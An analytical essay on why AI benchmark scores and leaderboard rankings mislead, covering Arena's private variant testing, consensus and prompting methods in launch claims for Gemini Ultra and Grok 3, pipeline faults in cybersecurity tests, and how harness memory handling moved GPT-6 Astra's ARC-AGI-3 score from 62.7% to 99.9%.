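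In the public Arena data studied, the top model's lead had a ratio of 2.47, which passed the usual test but not the stricter one. Another gap near the top, with a ratio of 3.9, passed both. Most gaps between neighbouring models near the top passed neither test. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, an older ranking of downloadable models, 391 of 394 leads over the next provider's model failed even the usual test. Hidden variants matter only for the few leads that pass the usual test.

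A top score can be too high even if every company enters only one model, because the top score is the highest of many noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. They scaled this excess to account for the samples being smaller than the full test, then subtracted it from the published top score.

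The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the largest was on a test with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, two entries tied for first place at 79.2% in a February 2026 snapshot, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025. Seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction, so any of the seven could easily have been due to luck.

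Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for the models on the leaderboard, so the score of a company that had privately tried many variants would need a larger correction.

### Unequal access to Arena's data

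Testing more private variants also gives a company more data, because Arena sends it more requests. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. A company that hosts its own model can see all the requests Arena sends to it. Developers who relied on someone else to host their models had to ask Arena for data, and could get only 20% of what it had collected on those models.

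The auditors estimated from the number of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, whose licences may restrict their use, and only 8.9% went to 41 models with fully open licences. LMArena replied that open models' share was 40.9%, and that the auditors had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. But the auditors' figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

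How often Arena shows each model also matters. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the battles the auditors sampled, while the highest figure for the Allen Institute was 3.4%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. These figures probably exaggerate the usual difference, because the daily samples contained only 100 to about 200 battles. With samples that small, picking the highest day overstates a company's usual share, just as picking the highest rating overstates a model's quality. OpenAI's 34%, for example, came from 100 battles on 28 February 2025, just after it released a preview of GPT-4.5.

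Past requests are useful because visitors repeat them. The auditors found that 7.3% of the requests Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data could help, they gave three versions of a small Cohere model the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

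| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The increase from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard is the "112%" gain in the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. LMArena correctly objected that this does not show a gain of that size on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Arena and ArenaHard rank models very similarly, with a correlation of 98.6%, but training that raises a score on one may not raise it equally on the other. The abstract of the later conference version still gives the 112% figure and names ArenaHard as the test.

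The experiment shows that Arena data can help a model a lot with Arena-style requests. It is less clear that this is overfitting, as the auditors suggest. The model may have learned the voters' tastes, or it may have become better at answering the questions people ask. The flat MMLU scores don't distinguish between these explanations, because a multiple-choice test measures neither. A test using ordinary requests from people who don't use Arena would be more informative.

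### Models that left the leaderboard

Singh and colleagues also examined how Arena retires old models. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost no new battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They describe all 205 as silently removed, but their percentages for each licence type imply that this total includes models Arena had officially retired. The number removed without notice was probably closer to 170. In all, Arena had retired about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, a modest difference.

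Removal can distort ratings because Arena compares many models indirectly. If A beats B and B beats C, the Bradley-Terry method predicts that A would beat C. This prediction is less reliable when visitors' requests change. Russian requests grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was removed early would keep a rating based mostly on requests in other languages.

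The auditors demonstrated the problem by simulating four models and two kinds of task. When they removed one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, the ranking of the four changed too. They chose extreme win rates, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation therefore shows that removing models can change a ranking, but not that removals have changed Arena's ranking much.

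### What Arena changed and what it still allows

Arena adopted several of the auditors' suggestions within months. Its revised *Chatbot Arena Policy* states that Arena began listing retired models publicly on 15 June 2025 and that every provider may test multiple variants. In July, Arena started a public log of changes to the leaderboard and its methods. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that on 18 September 2025 it introduced the "preliminary" tag for models it had tested anonymously before release.

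In April 2025, LMArena first proposed marking a score as provisional only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and requiring 2,000 fresh votes to remove the tag. The tag Arena adopted is an improvement because it covers any anonymously tested model, but Arena does not specify how many fresh votes a model needs to lose it.

The remaining error also depends on what Arena does with the old votes. Suppose the best of 27 identical variants has 3,000 votes from private testing and a rating that is 13 points too high. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to the old ones, the rating will still be about 8 points too high. If it uses only the fresh votes, the expected error disappears at once, though the rating becomes less precise. The policy does not commit Arena to either method. In both cases, the tag helps correct only the error that comes from luck, not any advantage from choosing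 the variant that voters like most.

Arena's current policy, dated 30 April 2026, does not limit how many private variants a provider can test. A provider can withdraw a variant before its rating stabilises, and Arena keeps the ratings of unreleased variants private. Arena also gives providers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

Outsiders may have less data for checking the ratings than they once expected. In its mid-2025 policy, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but in its current policy it promises only "a fraction of the data".

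Singh and colleagues recommend a stricter system, with a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every variant's score. The limit would reduce the luck and extra data that large companies get, but it would make Arena less useful for choosing between candidates. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they tried and how they chose them, or rescore the winner on new data. Readers could estimate the luck in a published rating from just the number of variants and the votes on each, but Arena's policy does not require anyone to disclose either for private tests.

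## How much do prompts, repeated attempts and reasoning effort change a score?

A better prompt, more attempts or more reasoning can raise a leading model's score on the same questions by well over ten percentage points. Rival models' scores often differ by less than that, so a chart can reverse their order if one score comes from a more generous method. Google published mixed-method comparisons for Gemini Ultra in 2023, and xAI did the same for Grok 3 in 2025.

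### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Google's main claim for Gemini Ultra was about MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Introducing Gemini* that the model had scored 90.0% and was the first to outperform human experts, whose estimated score is 89.8%. On a product page, Google listed this score beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and stated in a footnote that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

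GPT-4 was given five worked examples in its prompt and answered each question once. Gemini Ultra answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time (a chain of thought), and software combined the answers. Google's technical report, *Gemini*, gives results for both models with each method.

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
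| One direct answer, without written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Google's combined method | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 with only one of the four methods, and it beat the human experts only with that one. Google had measured 87.3% for GPT-4 with the same method, and using that score would have cut Gemini's lead from 3.6 points to 2.7. But according to the chart caption in the announcement, Google used its own figures for GPT-4 only where reported ones were missing.

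The combined method submits the most common of the 32 reasoned answers if enough of them agree. Otherwise, it submits the answer the model gives without reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model, using a separate set of validation questions.

For Gemini Ultra, the combination scored much higher than either the vote or the direct answer alone. It can be right only where at least one of them is right, so the direct answer must have been right and the vote wrong on at least 5% of the questions (90.0 minus 85.0), and the reverse must have been true on at least 6%. GPT-4 scored no higher with the combination than with the vote alone.

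The technical report is fair, since Google applied the method to both models and published the less flattering results too. The product page left most readers with the wrong impression, though some noticed the problem. In *Gemini 1.0*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that Ultra was behind with five examples, and wished for a button to run the 32-sample method in Google's chatbot. *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, a newsletter article, called the achievement misleading but mistakenly described the 32 samples as 32 examples in the prompt. Google's label for the method, "CoT@32", was evidently hard to interpret even for people who write about AI.

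Within a week, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded with *Steering at the Frontier* (2023), which reported 90.10% for GPT-4, just above Gemini Ultra's 90.04%. The work took Microsoft's researchers a couple of days. They adapted Medprompt, a prompting method, developed for medical questions, that combines the answers from several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls, 89.56% with 20, and 90.10% with 31 calls and some simpler prompts added.

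The two models therefore scored about the same on MMLU once each had a method tuned for it. But GPT-4's customers could not have reproduced the 90.10%, because the method required the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide. Microsoft also published results with simple prompts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 95.27% with no examples in the prompt, while Gemini Ultra's 94.4% came from a vote among 32 answers.

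### Grok 3 and the 64 answers

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that the model scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Grok 3 had answered each problem 64 times, and its most common answer had counted. With a single answer it scored 77.3%, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*.

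OpenAI staff objected that xAI's chart had no consensus score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* quotes xAI's Igor Babuschkin as replying, "We just used the same method you guys used".

Babuschkin had a point, because OpenAI had published a cons@64 score when it introduced its reasoning model o1. But OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* gives that score together with two others, so readers could see that voting added 9 points to o1's score on the 2024 AIME. The model averaged 74% with one answer, 83% with a consensus of 64, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 answers.

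Voting raised Grok 3's score by 16 points, from 77.3% to 93.3%, which is a large advantage to give only one side of a comparison. A rival that scored between those two figures with one answer would have appeared below Grok 3 in the chart, even though it would have beaten Grok 3 if both had been limited to one answer.

The text of xAI's announcement labels the 93.3% as a consensus of 64 answers, but it is less clear about the scores that follow, such as 95.8% for Grok 3 mini on the 2024 AIME, which have no label of their own. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a newsletter article, described the reasoning models as using a large but unspecified amount of computation. In the announcement, xAI also invites users to press a "Think" button, but mentions no option for getting a consensus of 64 answers.

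### What extra attempts are worth

If a model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it solves 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, of tasks within four attempts. Real models usually gain less because a model that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Suppose the model has a 50% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average is still 30%, but within four attempts it solves 94% of the easier half and 34% of the harder half, or 64% overall. The score could exceed 76% only if the attempts were deliberately varied, such as by telling the model to try a new approach after each failure.

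Results from repeated attempts at the same task can be very strongly correlated. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If attempts were independent and each had a 55.9% chance on every task, Sol would have solved 96% within four. The two scores are consistent with Sol having no chance on 31% of the tasks and an 81% chance per attempt on the rest. Other patterns would fit as well, but if this one is roughly right, Sol would solve no more than 69% of the tasks even with a hundred attempts.

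Majority voting can make a score worse. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common among 64 attempts. But if the model gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, the chance of a correct result falls from 40% with one attempt to 35% with a vote of three, and to about 5% with a vote of 64 (counting a tie as half correct).

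Voting helps most on tests like the AIME, where every answer is a number and a model can give many different wrong answers. It is riskier on a multiple-choice test with one tempting wrong option. A company that reports only a consensus score hides how often a customer who asks once will get a wrong answer.

### Twenty-six ways to ask the same questions

Scores can change a great deal even when each model gets one attempt and no extra reasoning. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 3,679 four-option questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU. Each model answered every question in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options, and took the answer from the text the model wrote. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which the model writes nothing and the software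 picks the option with the highest probability under the model, adjusted for length. Evaluators use all these methods, and Parupudi designed none of them to make a model fail.

Four models came first in at least one configuration. Google's Gemma 4 31B won 16, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B won eight, and Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B won one each. The single wins were by one and three questions, so they could easily have gone to another model, but the two main winners usually led by about 100 questions or more. Changing only the option labels from letters to digits moved first place from Gemma to Qwen in all six orders. Gemma's score ranged from 31% to 89%.

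Likelihood scoring changed the rankings most. It dropped Gemma to ninth and tenth place, and lifted Mixtral from 11th in the reference configuration to the top two. Readers who think this method is unsuitable for chat models can ignore those two configurations, which leaves Gemma with 16 wins and Qwen with eight. Some of the low scores may also reflect answers that the software could not read. Parupudi did not separate these from wrong answers, although the difference matters to users.

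Parupudi also found that models next to each other in the ranking were practically tied on the questions that both answered consistently, and concluded that such rankings rest on unstable questions. A question counted as consistent only if a model got it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. Gemma 4 31B got only 4% of questions right every time, and between 72 and 336 questions remained for each pair of neighbours. The near-ties are less striking given this definition, because models of similar ability would probably agree on nearly all of the remaining questions.

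Parupudi does not claim that the effects would be as large for leading commercial models, which outsiders cannot run under the same controls. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how much format matters when a model writes software or works as an agent.

### Eight cybersecurity tests, run twice

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They ran each benchmark first with its original pipeline (the whole procedure from prompt to final score), then with a standardised pipeline that kept the same questions and correct answers.

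A single setting could make a capable model score very low. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on the benchmark SecEval because the original pipeline limited answers to five tokens, while Microsoft's cloud service rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. On another benchmark, the software stopped the open model Qwen3.6 at the first line break, before it had finished reasoning. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points.

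Faults could also make a score far too high. On one task with 1,000 questions, the original grader left unreadable answers out of the total. It could read only two of the answers from Google's Gemma 4, and both were correct, so it gave the model 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong would have made the score far too low, at 0.2%. With the standardised pipeline, Gemma scored 70.9%.

Reading the raw answers would have revealed these faults. The typical effects were much smaller. Adding examples or step-by-step reasoning to plain prompts changed scores on one task by up to 40 points, but the median change was 7. Switching between reading answers from generated text and from probabilities changed scores by up to 41 points, with a median of 2.8.

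Even so, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark when the pipeline changed. The tenth, GPT-5.4, never moved by more than one. Sonnet 4.6 rose five places on one test, fell five on another and did not move on the other six. On a set of 100 security questions from MMLU, the new ranking was closer to the reverse of the old one than to the original, and all four models specialised in cybersecurity fell. A buyer who chose a specialised model for its rank on that test might have done better with a general one.

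The standardised ranking is not necessarily the right one. It relies on a language model as judge, and Berriche and colleagues describe their software as a diagnostic tool. Their most useful finding for interpreting an old score may be that 44 of the 72 pipeline settings they examined could not be reproduced from the benchmarks' documentation alone.

### The notes under recent launch tables

Developers now disclose more about their methods than Google's product page did in 2023. In the notes to its launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that scores are "the maximum at any effort". It also warns that production ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its system prompts and tools differ from those in the tests.

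Some of the notes considerably change what a score means. On a test of writing attacks for recently discovered browser flaws, the table lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Sol's score is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and Sol reached 11.5% with fewer limits. Readers who skip the footnote will think Astra scored seven times as high as Sol, but the ratio is about 3.4 if Sol's higher score is used.

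On the coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an additional developer message (instructions that come before the user's request). The message told Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated changes, and to follow the conventions of the existing code. OpenAI says the message resembles part of the one Astra receives in Codex and was not optimised for the test. On the main version of FrontierCode, Astra scored 53.3% and Sol 47.5%. OpenAI's note about the message mentions only Astra, so some of Astra's lead over Sol may come from the message. Anthropic's older Fable 5 scored slightly higher than Astra, at 53.5%.

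Google's notes for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the same week, also explain where rivals' scores came from. According to Marie, the scores are the developers' own figures unless Google states otherwise, and Google names the leaderboards it used for particular tests. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes changes to the tests themselves. According to OpenAI's footnotes, these changes include three modifications to BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, and altered tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer.

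Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld is ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5 or behind it, depending on which Opus 5 score is used. Anthropic reported 75.4%, and Google copied that figure into its own table. OpenAI used 70.2%, which the benchmark's creators had obtained with the official settings on tasks that need no internet access. Meta reported 68.3%. OpenAI's figure was a better choice than Anthropic's for this comparison, because the 75.4% probably came from Anthropic's altered version of the test.

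Marie's main objection to such tables is that a company can search for the best configuration of its new model while using older or lower-effort results for rivals. OpenAI's tables may have this problem despite their notes. Marie matched a row of Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores to the launch version of OpenAI's, although OpenAI has since changed two of them. If OpenAI copied a rival's score, that score is the maximum across effort levels only if the rival also tested every level.

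### When tuning is fair

Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair. *From Medprompt to o1*, a later study from Microsoft, found that worked examples in the prompt, which had been part of the method used with GPT-4, made o1 perform worse. Requiring five examples for both models would have put o1 at a disadvantage. It is fairer to spend equal effort finding a good method for each model, and to also publish a result with a plain prompt.

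Tuning is also less misleading when customers get a similar setup. The FrontierCode score with the added message is a reasonable guide for people who use Astra in Codex, because they get similar instructions automatically. It is a worse guide for a company that calls the model through the API and writes its own prompt. OpenAI could have served both groups by also publishing the score without the message. A score from a method that no customer can use, such as Microsoft's with GPT-4's hidden probabilities, can still be good evidence of what a model can do, provided that nobody presents it as the performance of a product.

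If a column reports only the maximum over effort levels, its scores may come from different levels on different tests, and then no single setting would give a customer all of them. Picking the highest result also adds some luck, as it does with private variants on Arena. If five effort levels were equally good and each result had a random error of one point, the highest would be about 1.2 points too high on average. That is more than Astra's 0.3-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on the coding test DeepSWE.

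Reporting only the highest scores hurts customers most when they need to know how much extra effort improves results. In the web application tests by Kryukov and colleagues, a table of maxima would have hidden how much better Astra did at maximum effort than at its default. ARC Prize instead lists reasoning settings separately, with a cost per task for each. In 2025, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 at $0.83 a task, while the more expensive o3-pro scored 4.9% at $7.55, both at high effort. The difference in scores could be due to chance, but a customer could see that paying nine times as much had brought no measurable improvement.

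## Which software around the model should a test use?

A plain harness shared by all models is usually best for comparing them, and the developer's own harness is better for finding out what customers can get. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another because the two harnesses managed the model's memory differently.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The possible moves are pressing one of five keys, pressing an undo button and clicking on a cell, and each game offers some of these. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

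The score compares the player's number of moves with people's. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. For each level of a game, the baseline h is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. If a model completes the level in a moves, then

level score = (min(1.15, h/a))²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level. It would get 4% at five times the baseline, which is where ARC Prize stops the attempt. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so a model that plays the first four levels of a five-level game at the human pace and fails the last gets only 67% for the game. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

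OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the benchmark.

Only moves in the game count towards the score, so a model can think for any length of time before each move without losing points. But if it loses its earlier findings, it may have to repeat an experiment, which uses extra moves. This makes the score very sensitive to how the harness handles memory.

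### Why forgetting hurt GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC Prize's standard harness shows the model the game and prompts it for a move. The system prompt includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so a model can use its reply to keep notes for later turns. Leading models did very badly with this harness at first. The best of four scored 0.5% when ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two later models in its title.

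GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. The low score still puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI looked through some of Sol's attempts and found two causes in the harness.

The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. It kept Sol's past moves and the brief notes written with them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so Sol had to interpret the game from scratch on every move. OpenAI trains its models with earlier reasoning left in the conversation, so the harness removed information that Sol had learned to use.

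The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 pictures, and fewer when a move sets off an animation. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 moves, so the harness could drop the start of the level before the model reached the end.

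OpenAI then ran the public games through its Responses API with two settings turned on. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Together, they raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. Because OpenAI turned on both settings at once, the two scores do not show how much each setting contributed.

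The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5. The two scores came from different harnesses and different games, because ARC Prize's official scores use the semi-private set. Opus 5 might also have scored higher at another effort setting, since ARC Prize had time to test it only at high effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

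In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5. This is only a rough guess. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its current testing policy describes them as harder.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

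In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra from both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The scores below are for the semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
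|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Even with effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. At that setting there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% probably came from the better handling of long histories.

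In the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, possibly because it wrote its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may have done the same reasoning in private and then lost it.

The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Raising the effort level usually lowered the cost too, perhaps because a model that understands a game finishes in fewer moves and so makes fewer requests.

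Small differences in the table mean little. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so the 1.3-point difference between high and max effort with the adapter could easily be chance. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which all 12 Astra runs exceeded. The whole table cost about $359,000 at retail prices, and few evaluators could afford that for every model.

### How 99.9% ended up beside 7.8%

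OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI says it used its Responses API harness with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". It does not mention there that the other two models had run without these changes.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued that the standard harness made Sol look worse than it was, and recommended comparing models with retained reasoning and compaction. By that recommendation, 7.8% was the wrong score for Sol. OpenAI could have rerun Sol on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's help, or printed Astra's 62.7% in the same row.

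The comparison spread widely. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology site The Next Web (TNW) acknowledges that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and that a follow-up article described human parity on the same basis. It says the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase. The 30.2% for Opus 5 was no more comparable with Astra's score. TNW notes that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

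Both scores, and the software behind the higher one, were public on the day of the launch. ARC Prize's post on X gave 63% first and then 99% "via a new provider adapter harness" (reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*, published in the trade magazine R&D World, Buntz (2026) also reported both results that day and explained that the higher one came from an OpenAI adapter.

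TNW's headline, by contrast, overstates the harness's effect. Sol had scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings, so the harness alone cannot explain the 99.9%. Astra played much better than Sol, and the harness let Astra retain what it had learned.

Readers had also made too much of Sol's low score. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8% score "scandalous" and contrasted it with the model's successes in mathematics and coding. OpenAI's experiment soon showed that much of this contrast came from the harness.

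### The case for a common harness

If each company tests its model with its own software, a gap between two scores may come from the software. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which rules out many such differences.

A special harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the test. To demonstrate an extreme case, ARC Prize released software that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying people's moves. It had also hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% without a harness to 97.1% with one on a variant of the game TR87, but scored 0% both ways on another game, BP35.

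*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. The example is limited evidence for that conclusion, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the report names as targets. The 97.1% result may therefore show that a harness helped on an unseen game. But the failure on BP35 does show that a good result on one game may not predict the result on another.

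The standard harness also lets people read what the model carries from one move to the next. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and its plans. With the adapter, some of what the model carries forward is reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

The standard harness also still separates the best models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports December scores for three of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2, presumably with an adapter.

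The three models score within 2.5 points of one another with adapters but are spread over 31 points without them, and the top-scoring model is different. The adapters added between 16 and 48 points, so nobody can estimate a model's score in one harness by adding a fixed amount to its score in the other.

The *Results* list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, in a column headed only with the benchmark's name. Some of the low scores, such as 5.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, may come from the standard harness. If so, a reader who compares models using this column will repeat the mistake made in September.

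### The case for the developer's harness

A common interface can suit one company's models better than another's. According to The Decoder, the dispute over Sol was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, even the official results did not compare Sol and Opus 5 on equal terms.

The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing AI with people. Human testers remember why they made their last move, and a person who kept only written notes between moves would probably play much worse. ARC Prize used the adapter, at max effort, when it found that Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is a reasonable basis for the comparison, though OpenAI's launch post quotes the 96% without naming the harness.

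Giving a model tools beyond memory weakens the comparison with people. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run code. In one maze game, Astra built a maze solver, added combat rules, and modelled the guards' patrols in a separate program. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

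OpenAI mainly argues that people get retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex. This is a good reason to publish the adapter score, but the adapter doesn't match every user's setup. Developers who use OpenAI's older interface, or write their own software to manage conversations, may get something closer to the standard harness. In the Astra launch post, OpenAI also introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier history instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. OpenAI planned to make this the default for Astra within weeks, after which the adapter score would describe an older way of managing memory.

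The harder problem is deciding which features a developer may use. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told OpenAI he would exclude harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings that are open to all API users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He accepted that companies would then have different settings, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

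OpenAI's two settings pass this test because OpenAI already used them in its products. ARC Prize had been stricter in the spring, warning in its technical report that even hand-picking a harness's configuration could inflate a score. A company that tried 20 general-purpose settings and reported the best result would follow Chollet's rule but still be tuning for the benchmark.

No rule can fully separate the model from the software either. ARC Prize gives models no tools in its official tests, but it accepts in its technical report that a model may be using some behind the developer's interface, out of outsiders' sight. It also expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to move behind that interface, and gives the example of written step-by-step reasoning, which outsiders first used with GPT-3 and which later became part of OpenAI's o1.

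ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels each with its harness. This is better than choosing one, because people use the scores for different purposes. The 99.9% is the relevant score for someone who wants to know whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. The 62.7% is more useful for studying how well Astra decides what to write down, or for comparing it with a rival under the same restrictions. For a buyer choosing between products, the relevant comparison is between adapter scores, but the best of these on ARC-AGI-3 are now too close to help much.

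### Coding agents and the machines they run on

Coding tests raise the same question because companies sell coding models together with a harness. Arena names the harness in the entry, so readers can see that a rating belongs to the model running in that harness. It listed GPT-5.5 with the Codex harness in May 2026. On 10 July it added "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness)" to its coding leaderboard, and on 31 July it added "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh" as a separate entry.

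Evaluators need several runs to tell a modest harness effect from chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 coding runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A single-run pass@1 score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The largest harness effects Epoch AI found on the same benchmark are well outside that range, but a gain of two or three points from a new harness could be due to chance.

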